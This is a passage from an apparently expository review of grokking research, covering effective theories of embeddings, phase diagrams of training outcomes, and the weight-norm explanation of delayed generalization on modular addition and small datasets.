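Recovering 90 percent takes about 108 examples, or 12 percent of the table. The accuracy of trained networks rose roughly where this estimate predicted, but with somewhat more data. The networks needed less extra data when Baek and colleagues built more of the relation into the decoder, for instance by giving it the squared difference of the two embeddings. So the network's design determines how many examples it needs beyond the minimum set by the data.

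### Why the theory fails on a circle

The theory has a deeper problem with modular addition. Suppose we keep the same conditions but require only that i + j and m + n have the same remainder after division by p. The pairs (k, 0) and (k − 1, 1) always have the same answer, so

E_k + E_0 = E_(k−1) + E_1,

which gives

E_k − E_(k−1) = E_1 − E_0.

Every step from one number's embedding to the next is therefore the same vector. In ordinary addition, this spaces the embeddings evenly along a line. In modular addition, 0 follows p − 1, so p equal steps lead back to the starting point. The steps sum to zero, so each step is zero and all the embeddings coincide.

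The conserved quantities forbid exactly this collapse, so the loss can't reach zero. One might hope that a circle is at least the best compromise, but the loss doesn't favour a circle either. With p = 3, the whole table gives three conditions, and one of them is 2E_0 = E_1 + E_2. When the embeddings sum to zero, E_1 + E_2 equals −E_0, so the violation is 3E_0. The other two violations are 3E_1 and 3E_2. The average of their squares is 3Z₀, and the effective loss is 3 wherever the embeddings are. The same cancellation happens for every odd p. With the whole table in the training set, every centred arrangement has the loss

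ℓ_eff = 4(p + 3)/(p² − 1).

Embeddings arranged in a perfect circle have the same loss as randomly scattered ones, and no force acts on any embedding. If the training set omits some pairs, the loss can be lower for some arrangements than for others, but only because of which pairs are missing.

Modulo 5, for example, 0 + 0, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 all give 0. If the numbers sit in order on a circle of radius 1, with 0 at the point (1, 0), the three sums of embeddings are (2, 0), (0.62, 0) and (−1.62, 0). These sums are all different, and the same is true for every answer and every odd p. A perfect circle therefore has an RQI of 0, even though networks with circular embeddings can generalize perfectly.

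Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that their toy setting extends to every commutative group (an operation in which order doesn't matter and each step can be undone), including modular addition. The model's design does extend this way, but the effective loss and the injective decoder behind their second proposition do not. A decoder that adds modulo p has to give the same answer to sums that lie far apart, so it can't be injective unless all the embeddings coincide.

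### Letting the decoder set the distance

The three sums in the modulo 5 example lie on one line through the centre of the circle. A decoder that ignores distance from the centre and gives the same answer on both sides of it would treat them as the same point. Liu and colleagues suggest this kind of repair in their paragraph on limitations. Two sums inside one "pizza slice" are close under a distance defined by the decoder, so they could satisfy the parallelogram condition if the theory used that distance. But the theory would lose its main convenience, because predicting the embeddings would then require knowing the decoder.

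In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) worked out such forces for a small network with two-dimensional embeddings, trained on addition modulo 17. Sums with the same answer attract each other, while sums with different answers repel each other, more strongly the closer they are. A third force, alignment, acts between sums on the same side of the centre. It pushes a sum towards the direction of others with the same answer and away from the direction of those with different answers, so sums can align without being at the same point.

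Muşat then simulated 17 particles under these forces alone, keeping their average at zero and their spread constant, as in the effective theory. The particles formed grids and circles like those in the trained networks. None of 100 runs produced a circle when the alignment force was half as strong as the attraction, but 17 did when the two were equal, and 56 did when the alignment force was twice as strong. Weight decay had a similar effect in the trained networks. None of 100 networks formed a circle without it, and 18 did at the highest setting. Muşat argues that weight decay keeps the decoder's weights small, so the decoder has to rely mainly on direction. The force formulas are informed guesses, based on a qualitative argument about the decoder rather than derived from its equations.

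Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain more exactly how the decoder shapes the embeddings. The output layer holds one vector for each candidate answer, and the error signal passed back through it is always a combination of those vectors. If these vectors lie in one plane, the signal can move the embeddings only within that plane, while weight decay shrinks any part of them outside it. Tan and colleagues take the plane from experiments, so their account explains why the embeddings follow the decoder but not why the decoder's vectors come to lie in a plane.

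It is also possible to solve for the decoder instead of guessing its forces. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, assumes that the decoder always adapts fully to the current embeddings, the opposite of the near-frozen decoder in the 2022 theory. For a two-layer network with squared-error loss and very weak weight decay, the best output layer has an exact formula. Substituting it leaves a cost that depends only on the embeddings, proportional to

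|E|² + Tr(Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y).

Here |E|² is the total squared length of the embeddings, Y contains the correct answers, K measures how similar the network's hidden activations are for any two training pairs, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is the squared size of the smallest output layer that fits the training set. It tends to be small when pairs with the same answer produce similar activations, so this loss uses similarity between activations instead of ordinary distance between sums of embeddings.

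Musat simulated this flow for addition modulo 37, with 70 percent of the unordered pairs in the training set. The training loss was zero from the first step because the decoder always fitted the training data perfectly. Held-out accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100 percent after about 2,000, by which time the embeddings had formed circles of several frequencies. This effective theory reproduces the circles and the delay in generalization, but only for two-layer networks with squared-error loss, not transformers.

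## Four outcomes of training and what separates them

In the 2022 effective theory the decoder barely learns, and in Musat's theory it adapts instantly. In an ordinary network the embeddings and the decoder learn together, and the result depends on which learns faster. To map this dependence, Liu and colleagues trained networks over a grid of settings and sorted the runs into four outcomes, which they call phases.

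| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | None to measure |
| Confusion | No | No | None to measure |

The 1,000-step rule can give odd results. A network that fits its training set at step 50 and generalizes at step 900 counts as comprehension, although generalizing took 18 times as long as fitting. A network that fits at step 50,000 and generalizes at step 51,500 counts as grokking.

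### A race between embeddings and decoder

The first diagrams used the toy model of ordinary addition, with p = 10, one-dimensional embeddings, 45 training pairs and 10 held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder separately, each from 0.00001 to 0.01.

With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the network memorized. The decoder learned to turn the embeddings' random starting positions into the right labels, which left little training error to push the embeddings into order. With a very slow decoder and fast embeddings, the network generalized late because the decoder took so long to learn the labels. The best results came when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

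In three more diagrams, Liu and colleagues fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 10 when the decoder was trained to reproduce label vectors, and from 0 to 20 when it was trained to pick the answer from a list. One diagram covered the permutation group S3, the six ways of reordering three objects, with 24 of the 36 ordered pairs used for training and weight decay up to 10.

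All three diagrams have a similar arrangement of the four phases. When the decoder learns quickly, low weight decay leads to memorization and high weight decay leads to confusion. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization.

The position of the confusion phase follows from the decoder's optimizer, AdamW, which shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 10, the decoder loses 10 percent of every weight per step, so it can hardly retain anything it learns. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the same weight decay removes only 0.01 percent per step.

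A shortage of data can't explain the memorization in these diagrams. The addition networks trained on 82 percent of the pairs, about twice the critical fraction of 40 percent. The training fraction for S3 was 67 percent, and the RQI showed a transition at about 50 percent.

The small test sets are a weakness, however, because a network has to get all ten held-out pairs right to pass 90 percent. The sums 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from only one pair, and a random split has a 56 percent chance of holding out at least one of those four pairs. The run would then stay in the memorization phase even if its embeddings were perfectly ordered.

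Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) replicated the toy phase diagrams in *[Re] “Towards Understanding Grokking”*. They rewrote the experiments from scratch and obtained the same phases, after the MIT group supplied details missing from the original paper, such as the activation function.

Small batches (few training examples per step) combined with a slow decoder led to grokking, while large batches led to comprehension. Starting the embeddings close together also favoured comprehension, but weight decay on the embeddings made little difference. AlquBoj and colleagues later derived a ratio between the learning rates of the embeddings and the weights after them that speeds up generalization. They also note that the embeddings of rarely sampled symbols get few useful updates while weight decay keeps shrinking them.

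### Weight decay and dropout in the transformer

The transformer trained on addition modulo 53 grokked when its embeddings and decoder had the same optimizer settings. Liu and colleagues then applied weight decay to the decoder alone, and the model generalized much earlier.

The toy model had shown no such benefit from weight decay. Liu and colleagues suspect that the number of dimensions explains the difference. Each number has one coordinate in the toy model but 256 in the transformer, so the transformer's decoder has far more ways to tell the training pairs apart, and weight decay pushes it toward a simpler one. They did not test this. Another possible reason is that the transformer has to learn how to combine its two inputs, whereas the toy model has a built-in way of combining them.

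Dropout had an even larger effect. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to rely on memorized details. With strong dropout in the decoder, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. Weight decay and dropout both restrain the decoder, so these results fit the idea of a race between the embeddings and the decoder, although neither experiment measured how fast the embeddings became ordered relative to the decoder.

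### Predicting the boundary from two learning rates

*GenEFT*, which treats embeddings as interacting particles, turns the race into a formula. In the linear model of Baek and colleagues, the starting values of a (the decoder's sensitivity) and c (the gap) help decide whether two embeddings meet. If both start as random draws from normal distributions with widths σ_a and σ_c, the probability that the embeddings meet is

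(2/π) arctan[(σ_a/σ_c) √(η_x/2η_A)],

where η_x and η_A are again the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder. With equal widths and equal learning rates, this gives 39 percent. Making the embeddings learn ten times faster raises it to 73 percent, and making the decoder ten times faster lowers it to 14 percent.

Baek and colleagues tested this on their 30-item relations, each of which can be represented as a graph with an arrow wherever the relation holds. The three relations were "has the same remainder after division by 3", "is less than" and "belongs to the other of two groups". The networks had two-dimensional embeddings and trained on 75 percent of the entries, with the same phase thresholds as in 2022. The boundary between generalizing and memorizing fell in about the same place for all three relations, which agrees with the formula because it has no term that depends on the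 task.

The reported boundary runs in a different direction from the one the formula predicts. The formula depends only on the ratio of the learning rates, so raising both tenfold should change nothing. Yet Baek and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that generalization requires the product of the learning rates to be below about 10⁻⁷. Under that rule, faster embeddings hurt generalization as much as a faster decoder does, whereas in the formula they help it. Either the paper misstates the measured slope or the experiment contradicts the theory.

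Baek and colleagues also varied the decoder's depth and found that generalization was best at intermediate depths. A decoder that is too simple can't decode even well-arranged embeddings, so training ends in confusion. One that is too powerful can decode any arrangement, including a random one, so it memorizes. The embeddings don't receive a useful training signal in either case.

### Does better tuning remove the delay?

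Because grokking lies between comprehension and memorization, Liu and colleagues suggested that it is an undesirable phase caused by poorly tuned settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* tests this on addition modulo 97, with 20 percent of the table used for training and a threshold of 99 percent accuracy. It compares a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers that here receives the sum of the two embeddings. The effect of weight decay on a four-layer MLP was as follows.

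| Weight decay | Networks that generalized | Average delay after fitting (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | did not generalize in 400,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | did not fit the training set |

Tuning greatly shortened the delay but never removed it. Doubling the best weight decay stopped the networks from fitting the training data at all, so as weight decay increased, they went from memorization to grokking to confusion, with no comprehension in between. The transformer's shortest average delay was 24,000 steps, at a weight decay of 5, the highest value in the sweep.

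This counts against the idea that weight decay alone can eliminate grokking. But the experiments did not include dropout or a separate learning rate for the decoder, and they used a small training set because larger ones gave no delay. Liu and colleagues may still be right that some combination of settings would eliminate grokking.

The other comparisons show how easily a badly chosen setting can look like a property of the network:

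- **Depth.** Two-layer MLPs usually grokked, and all five four-layer MLPs failed. The paper suggests that the four-layer networks were stuck in a memorizing solution, but its results list no step at which any of them fitted the training data, so they were in the confusion phase. With twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, all five four-layer networks grokked. Eight-layer networks grokked in three runs out of five, with added shortcut connections and normalization to stabilize training.
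- **Activation function.** This is the nonlinear operation applied inside each layer. In four-layer MLPs with the lighter weight decay, networks using a smooth function called GELU generalized about four times sooner than networks using ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With the heavier weight decay and narrower layers, GELU networks never generalized, while two of five ReLU networks did.
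- **Architecture.** The transformer's average delay was 1.11 times the MLP's at first, and 1.90 times after separate tuning of each network's weight decay. The paper attributes the small initial gap to a poor setting for the transformer. But the transformer's five-run average was 50,800 steps both before and after tuning, so the gap grew only because the MLP improved. The two networks also used different optimizers, and the transformer's delays varied widely between runs.

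Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* that the data and the network's design matter more than the training settings. They compare the region of weights with low training loss to the region with low held-out loss. If the regions coincide, any network that fits its training data also generalizes, so no choice of learning rate or weight decay can cause a delay between the two. Almost by definition, grokking requires regions that overlap only partly, so that training can enter the low-training-loss region long before it reaches the overlap.

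Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on a random half of the addition table modulo 97, and it grokked. They then changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always either both in training or both held out. In ten runs with different splits and random starts, held-out accuracy stayed low. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together from 100 towards 70 percent.

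The new split contains less information than the old one, because a random half of the table includes about 75 percent of the unordered pairs in at least one order, while the symmetric half includes only 50 percent. In principle, 50 percent should still be enough, since the transformers in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* generalized from about 36 percent. These runs might have generalized with other settings or longer training.

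### Phases and the length of training

Whether a run counts as grokking or memorization depends on when the researcher stops training. Of five two-layer MLPs with identical settings in that study, three generalized between steps 22,000 and 34,000, one at step 212,000, and one not within 400,000. By the 2022 thresholds, the first three grokked and the other two memorized. Shabalin and colleagues likewise argued that the memorization phase in Liu and colleagues' phase diagram for handwritten digits is "even more delayed grokking".

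Some boundaries may not depend on the time limit. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the fact that weight decay keeps pulling a network's outputs away from the exact labels. Some error therefore remains after the network answers every training pair correctly, and this error continues to change the network's features. Let S measure how strongly training can change the output in one direction useful for addition, and let w be the weight decay. In their simplified model,

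dS/dt = 2w[g/(S + 2w) − S],

where g is a positive constant. The remaining error drives the growth in the first term, and weight decay causes the shrinkage in the second. The network generalizes when S passes a certain threshold.

For small w, the number of steps this takes is roughly proportional to 1/(ηw), where η is the learning rate. Training for longer therefore moves the boundary between memorization and grokking. But S can't exceed √(w² + g) − w, which falls as w rises. Once this limit is below the threshold, the network never generalizes, so training for longer doesn't move this second boundary.

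Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 MLPs on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each and found boundaries with the predicted shapes. They fitted the constants to those same boundaries, so the experiment doesn't test their predicted positions. A grid of 1,890 transformers also showed the inverse relation between learning rate and weight decay.

In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes perfectly sharp in the limit of infinite system size. Zhao points out that grokking experiments usually have no such limit. He asks for an order parameter, which is a measurement that is small in one phase and large in the other, preferably something other than the accuracy that needs explaining. Žunkovič and Ilievski built two simplified models in which grokking is a true phase transition, and calculated its behaviour exactly.

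The best evidence for modular addition itself comes from *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses p as the size of the system. Its order parameter compares the variance in the five leading directions of a transformer's internal vectors with the variance in all the others, so it is large when a few directions dominate. The researchers trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions, then ran a finer grid with primes up to 397.

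As p grew, the change from low to high values became steeper. Curves of a statistic computed from the spread between runs, one for each p, crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, or 0.42 on the finer grid. The largest fluctuations between runs also kept growing with p, whereas in a gradual change they should level off. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the order parameter jumps or changes continuously at the transition.

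Their result concerns the amount of data rather than learning rates or weight decay, and they measured networks at the end of training, so it supports a real boundary between memorizing and generalizing but not one between comprehension and grokking. The time limit may matter here too. Every network trained for 40,000 steps with 512 examples per step. At a training fraction of 0.4, that is about 2,300 passes through the data for p = 149 but only 325 for p = 397. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, three of five transformers trained on 20 percent of the table with the same weight decay generalized only after step 40,000, so longer training might move the boundary well below 0.4.

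## Weight norm as an explanation of the delay

In the phase diagrams, weight decay strongly affected how long a network took to generalize. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues explain this effect by the time weight decay takes to shrink weights that started too large.

### The reduced loss

A network's weights form one long vector, with a length (the norm, w) and a direction. W*(w) is the weight vector with the lowest training loss when the norm is fixed at w and only the direction varies. The reduced training loss at norm w is the training loss of W*(w), and the reduced test loss is the loss of the same weights on held-out examples. Because W*(w) is chosen using only the training examples, the reduced test loss is usually higher than the lowest test loss possible at that norm.

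Liu and colleagues approximated W*(w) by rescaling all the weights to the chosen norm after every training step and treating the weights at the end of training as the best direction. They give each norm as an initialization scale, a multiple of the standard starting weights in the PyTorch software library.

The argument's first premise is that the reduced training loss, plotted against weight norm, is L-shaped. It starts high, falls to almost zero, and then stays flat. The loss is high at small norms because small weights can't produce large enough outputs. For example, in a three-layer network with ReLU activations and no biases (constants added at each layer), halving every weight divides the output by eight. The loss stays near zero at large norms because many different sets of weights fit the training data.

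The second premise is that the reduced test loss is U-shaped in the weight norm and lowest in a middle range, the Goldilocks zone. The name comes from Fort and Scherlis's *The Goldilocks zone* (2018). They trained image classifiers whose weights could move only within small random slices of weight space. In a certain range of norms, the loss curved upwards in almost every random direction. When they also held the norm fixed, accuracy on held-out images dropped both above and below this range. But a network confined to a small slice may score badly because it can't fit its training data, so their result doesn't establish a U-shaped curve for networks that can.

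One objection to the second premise is that a ReLU network without biases can represent the same classifiers at every norm. Multiplying all its weights by the same positive number changes all its logits by a common factor, so the highest logit stays highest. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that the effect of the norm can't come from what the network can express.

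One of the *Omnigrok* authors accepted a version of this objection in an online discussion, *Paper Summary: Omnigrok: Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data*, and suggested that the claim should be about how dense generalizing solutions are in different regions, rather than whether they exist. Generalizing solutions exist at a large norm, but an optimizer that starts from random weights tends to find one that doesn't generalize. The U-shaped curve therefore describes the results of training, and could change with the optimizer or the task. The paper describes the shape as "empirically common rather than provably universal".

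### Deriving the delay

If both premises hold, a network that starts with too large a norm will first move to a nearby solution that fits the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so its gradient is tiny and weight decay is the main force left. AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ at each step, where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay. If nothing else moves the weights, a norm that starts at w₀ shrinks exponentially:

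w(t) ≈ w₀ exp(−ηγt).

It reaches the Goldilocks zone, at norm w_c, after

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ)

steps. (*Omnigrok* leaves out η by measuring time in different units.)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a network that starts at twice the target norm needs ln 2/0.001, or about 690, steps to reach it. With a weight decay of 0.1, it needs about 6,900. Starting at four times the target norm only doubles the number of steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting norm. Without weight decay, the formula gives an infinite delay unless something else in training lowers the norm. A network that starts below the target norm should generalize without a delay.

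The derivation can't be quite right, because the direction of the weights has to change as well as their norm. If weight decay only shrank all the weights in proportion, a ReLU network without biases would keep giving the same answers, including the wrong ones. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved how the direction changes when weight decay is very small. The network first follows the path it would take without weight decay and reaches a connected set of solutions where the gradient is zero. Then, over a time proportional to 1/γ, it drifts along this set in whichever direction lowers the norm fastest, while the training loss keeps it on the set.

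While the weights stay on the set, weight decay can act only along it, which usually slows the fall in the norm. In this limit, the simple formula therefore gives the shortest time the norm could take to reach its target. The proof excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because on those tasks the weights would grow forever without weight decay.

For classification, Lyu and colleagues had already proved that a class of smooth networks with very large starting weights and small weight decay γ has a sharp transition at a time close to 1/γ times the logarithm of the initialization scale. This has the same form as the *Omnigrok* formula.

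Neither proof shows that a network with a lower norm generalizes better. Boursier and colleagues note that their theorem implies nothing about test loss. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task in which a network first generalized and later stopped, as training moved it towards the solution that weight decay favours. They call this "misgrokking". So weight decay explains why a network changes slowly after fitting its data, but whether the change improves generalization depends on the task.

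### A student network that imitates a teacher

Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task. They created a "teacher" network with random weights, five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. They then trained a "student" network with the same design but different starting weights to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 100 random inputs, with another 100 for testing. They counted an output as correct if its error was below 0.01.

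As expected, the reduced training loss fell to almost zero at an initialization scale of about 1 and stayed there at larger scales, and the reduced test loss was lowest near the same value. The teacher's weights had a scale of 1, so the Goldilocks zone was likely to fall there in this experiment.

Students that started at a scale of 0.5 generalized quickly at all three weight decays tried, 0, 0.03 and 1. At a scale of 2, the student never generalized without weight decay, generalized late at 0.03, and generalized sooner at 1. In a finer sweep between 0.03 and 1, the time to fit the training set didn't depend on weight decay, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.0003, halving the norm by weight decay alone would take about 2,300 steps at a weight decay of 1 and 77,000 at 0.03.

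### Producing a delay on digits, reviews and molecules

Standard starting weights are usually no larger than those in the Goldilocks zone, which would explain why engineers rarely see grokking. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to cause it by making the starting weights larger. They also had to use much smaller training sets, because with plenty of data the training and test curves had similar shapes.

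Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using squared error and enlarged starting weights. The network quickly fitted the training images, but its accuracy on held-out images improved much later. Their earlier paper on effective theory used the same method and counted a run as generalizing once it reached only 60 percent accuracy. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment, and the network ended at 89.8 percent. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the delay, with weights eight times the standard size, but the weight norm rose, fell or stayed level depending on the optimizer.

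With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the Goldilocks zone was wider, and Liu and colleagues had to multiply the starting weights by 100 to get a delay. With that scaling, held-out accuracy rose early to between 30 and 40 percent, stayed there for a long time, and finally reached about 75 percent. This is much weaker grokking than on modular addition.

**Film reviews.** The network, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one word at a time), classified IMDb reviews as positive or negative. With 1,000 reviews, starting weights six times the standard size and a weight decay of 1, it fitted the training set within 100 steps and began to generalize gradually at around step 1,000. With standard starting weights and no weight decay, it generalized early, but because both settings changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

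**Molecules.** A network had to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons, using QM9, a collection of data on small molecules. With 200 training molecules and starting weights three times the standard size, test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. With standard starting weights, there was no such delay. Neither run used weight decay, so the formula can't explain when the drop occurred. The researchers inferred that training had some implicit regularization, meaning that it favored simpler solutions without being explicitly set to do so.

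These experiments are good evidence that large starting weights can delay generalization when data is scarce, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. In the same online discussion, the *Omnigrok* author said that the gap between training and test performance at large norms often appeared only with reduced datasets, and that the reason was still unclear. The author also doubted that the result was very relevant to training large language models.

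The reduced losses can also be used to define a critical dataset size when the right embeddings are unknown. For MNIST, Liu and colleagues plotted test error against both the norm and the number of training images. The region of low error was wide for large datasets and narrowed to a tip as the datasets got smaller. The tip marks the smallest dataset for which some norm gives error that low. Close to this size, the time to generalize rose rapidly, as it does on arithmetic.

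### Why arithmetic needs no enlarged weights

Networks learning modular addition grok from standard starting weights, so the argument needs another step. Liu and colleagues propose that the target norm depends on the embeddings:

w_c(disordered embeddings) > w_c(ordered embeddings).

A decoder has more to learn when the embeddings are disordered. For ordinary addition with p = 10, it has to label 19 different sums if the embeddings are evenly spaced and 55 if they are random. A weight norm that suits the random embeddings at the start of training is therefore too large for the ordered embeddings that generalize.

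To study this, the researchers returned to the toy model of ordinary addition and summarized its embeddings with one number, the representation messiness m:

R = m R_random + (1 − m) R_linear.

The embeddings are a random arrangement, R_random, at m = 1 and an evenly spaced line, R_linear, at m = 0. For each combination of w and m, the researchers froze the embeddings and the norm, trained only the direction of the decoder's weights, and recorded the losses.

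The result is a map with two regions. Where the norm is small, the training loss is high. Where it is large, the training loss is close to zero whether or not the embeddings are in order, because a decoder with large weights can memorize any arrangement. The test loss, by contrast, depends strongly on the order of the embeddings. With ℓ as the reduced training loss, the network moves across this map according to

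dw/dt = −η_D(∂ℓ/∂w + γw),

dm/dt = −η_R ∂ℓ/∂m,

where η_D and η_R are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings.

A typical path has three parts:

1. The network starts with disordered embeddings and a high training loss. The gradient is steep, so it quickly moves to larger norms and fits the training set.
2. In the flat region, the gradient is almost zero and the embeddings stop changing. Weight decay lowers the logarithm of the norm at a constant speed, η_Dγ.
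3. At the border between the regions, the decoder becomes too small to memorize so many separate answers, and training error returns. The gradient pushes towards larger norms and tidier embeddings, while weight decay keeps pushing towards smaller norms. The network slides along the border until the embeddings are in order.

The third part fits the earlier picture of a race between the embeddings and the decoder, because a fast decoder removes training error too early and weight decay restores some of it.

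The time spent on the second and third parts follows from the geometry. Let L be the total fall in the logarithm of the norm, h the fall in messiness, and φ the angle between the border and the norm axis. The network covers a distance of L − h/tan φ at speed η_Dγ, then a distance of h/sin φ along the border at the lower speed η_Dγ cos φ. Adding the two times gives

t = (L + h tan φ) / (η_Dγ).

For example, suppose L = 2, h = 1 and the border is at 45 degrees, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network spends 1,000 steps in the flat region and 2,000 on the border. The original formula, which ignores the embeddings, would give 2,000 steps in total.

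The size of the training set changes the border. With 45 or 55 training pairs, it led to the generalizing solution, and it was less steep with 55, so generalization should come sooner. With 25 or 35 pairs, it didn't lead there at all, so no amount of training would help. (If p was 10, as in the earlier toy experiments, this threshold is well above the 22 pairs that the effective loss predicts.)

Liu and colleagues call this analysis a "thought experiment". It assumes that the decoder's direction adjusts instantly and that the embeddings move in a straight line from their random positions to their final ones. The time formula also assumes that the embeddings and decoder have equal learning rates. The formula implies that raising both rates together shortens the delay. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a model with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorizes, because the rates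 in that case are unequal.

They made a similar map for MNIST. The messy representation was the original image, and the tidy one was an image whose pixels all equalled the correct digit, so a 2 became a square filled with 2s. The training and test losses were similar across the map, and neither depended much on messiness. Raw images are already good enough for a network to classify most digits correctly. According to the researchers, better representations might raise accuracy on MNIST from 95 to 100 percent, whereas on arithmetic they raise it from chance to 100 percent. This explains why the delay is much more dramatic on arithmetic. But the MNIST map used the full dataset of 60,000 images, so some of the contrast may come from the amount of data rather than the kind of task.

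### Holding the norm fixed

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained on addition modulo 113. In normal training, the network's weight norm rose while it fit the training set, peaked during overfitting, and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. Memorizing can therefore make the norm too large even when a network starts with standard weights.

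The researchers then reduced the starting weights to 0.8 times their standard size and held the norm at that value throughout training. The delay nearly disappeared, with training and test accuracy rising almost together. Because the researchers set the norm themselves, this is stronger evidence than the falling norm in the first run, which could have been a side effect of generalization.

Why this works is less clear. In the online discussion, the *Omnigrok* author wondered whether the constraint stops the network from forming the parts that memorize. A reader suggested that a fixed norm prevents the network from lowering its training loss by simply scaling up all its logits once its training answers are correct. If that were the whole explanation, any fixed norm would work equally well, but *Omnigrok* claims that some norms are much better than others. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026),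 in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, later found that networks generalize at many fixed norms but take much longer at higher ones.

### Measured delays

The formula predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay. Liu and colleagues found that this held over roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay for the transformer trained on 30 percent of the addition table modulo 113. Some random initializations were consistently slower than others, but each followed the same relation. For a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with starting weights nine times the standard size, the relation held only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Higher values disrupted training, and with much lower ones the network generalized sooner than predicted, perhaps because of implicit regularization.

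In the four-layer networks from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a tenfold increase in weight decay also shortened the delay, by a factor of about nine. But the relation isn't specific to grokking. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, had already found that the time to reach the best test accuracy is inversely proportional to the strength of a closely related penalty on large weights. Any explanation in which weight decay slowly changes the network would predict a similar relation.

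A stricter test puts measured norms into the formula. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs for each weight decay. They recorded each network's squared norm when it had fitted its training set and again after it generalized. Weight decay shrinks the squared norm twice as fast as the norm, so the predicted delay is the logarithm of the ratio of squared norms, divided by 2ηγ.

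| Weight decay | Squared norm after fitting | Squared norm after generalizing | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,000 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The agreement is close for a formula with no adjustable constants. However, the prediction uses the norm after generalization, which isn't known in advance. The table therefore confirms that weight decay sets how fast the norm falls between the two events, but it doesn't show that reaching a certain norm makes the network generalize. The squared norm after generalization is also about seven times as large in the first row as in the last, which makes the norm 2.7 times as large, so no single target norm applies at every weight decay.

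In ten runs at a weight decay of 1, Truong and colleagues also fitted the rate at which the squared norm fell and obtained 0.14 percent per step. Weight decay alone would shrink it faster, by 0.2 percent per step. The slower fall fits the proof by Boursier and colleagues, in which the training loss counteracts part of the shrinkage. Truong and colleagues concluded instead that AdamW shrinks weights faster than weight decay alone, because they compared their figure with 0.1 percent, the rate at which weight decay alone shrinks the unsquared norm.

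Outside this range of weight decay, the formula is less useful. At 0.01, none of the networks generalized within 15,000 steps, but the formula predicts a delay of around 100,000 steps, so the runs were too short to test it. At 2, three of ten networks generalized, after more than 40,000 steps on average. Their squared norm was about 600 both when they fitted the training set and after they generalized, so the formula would have predicted no delay.

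The formula also underestimated the effect of the learning rate in the experiments of Truong and colleagues. It predicts that reducing the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 makes generalization take ten times as long, but the average time rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000, or 57 times as long. The dependence on starting weights is uncertain. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* reports that the delay grew almost linearly with the initialization scale, whereas the formula predicts logarithmic growth.

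The best support for a common target norm comes from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, which measured the typical size of a weight at the moment of generalization. In five networks of the same width, this size averaged 0.022 and varied by only about 15 percent, although the networks differed in design and generalized at different times. The activation function affected how quickly a network reached this value, but not the value itself. However, all of the networks generalized near the end of the norm's decline, when it was levelling off, so their norms might have been similar at any late step, whether or not that level caused them to generalize.

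## Tests of the weight-norm explanation and its rivals

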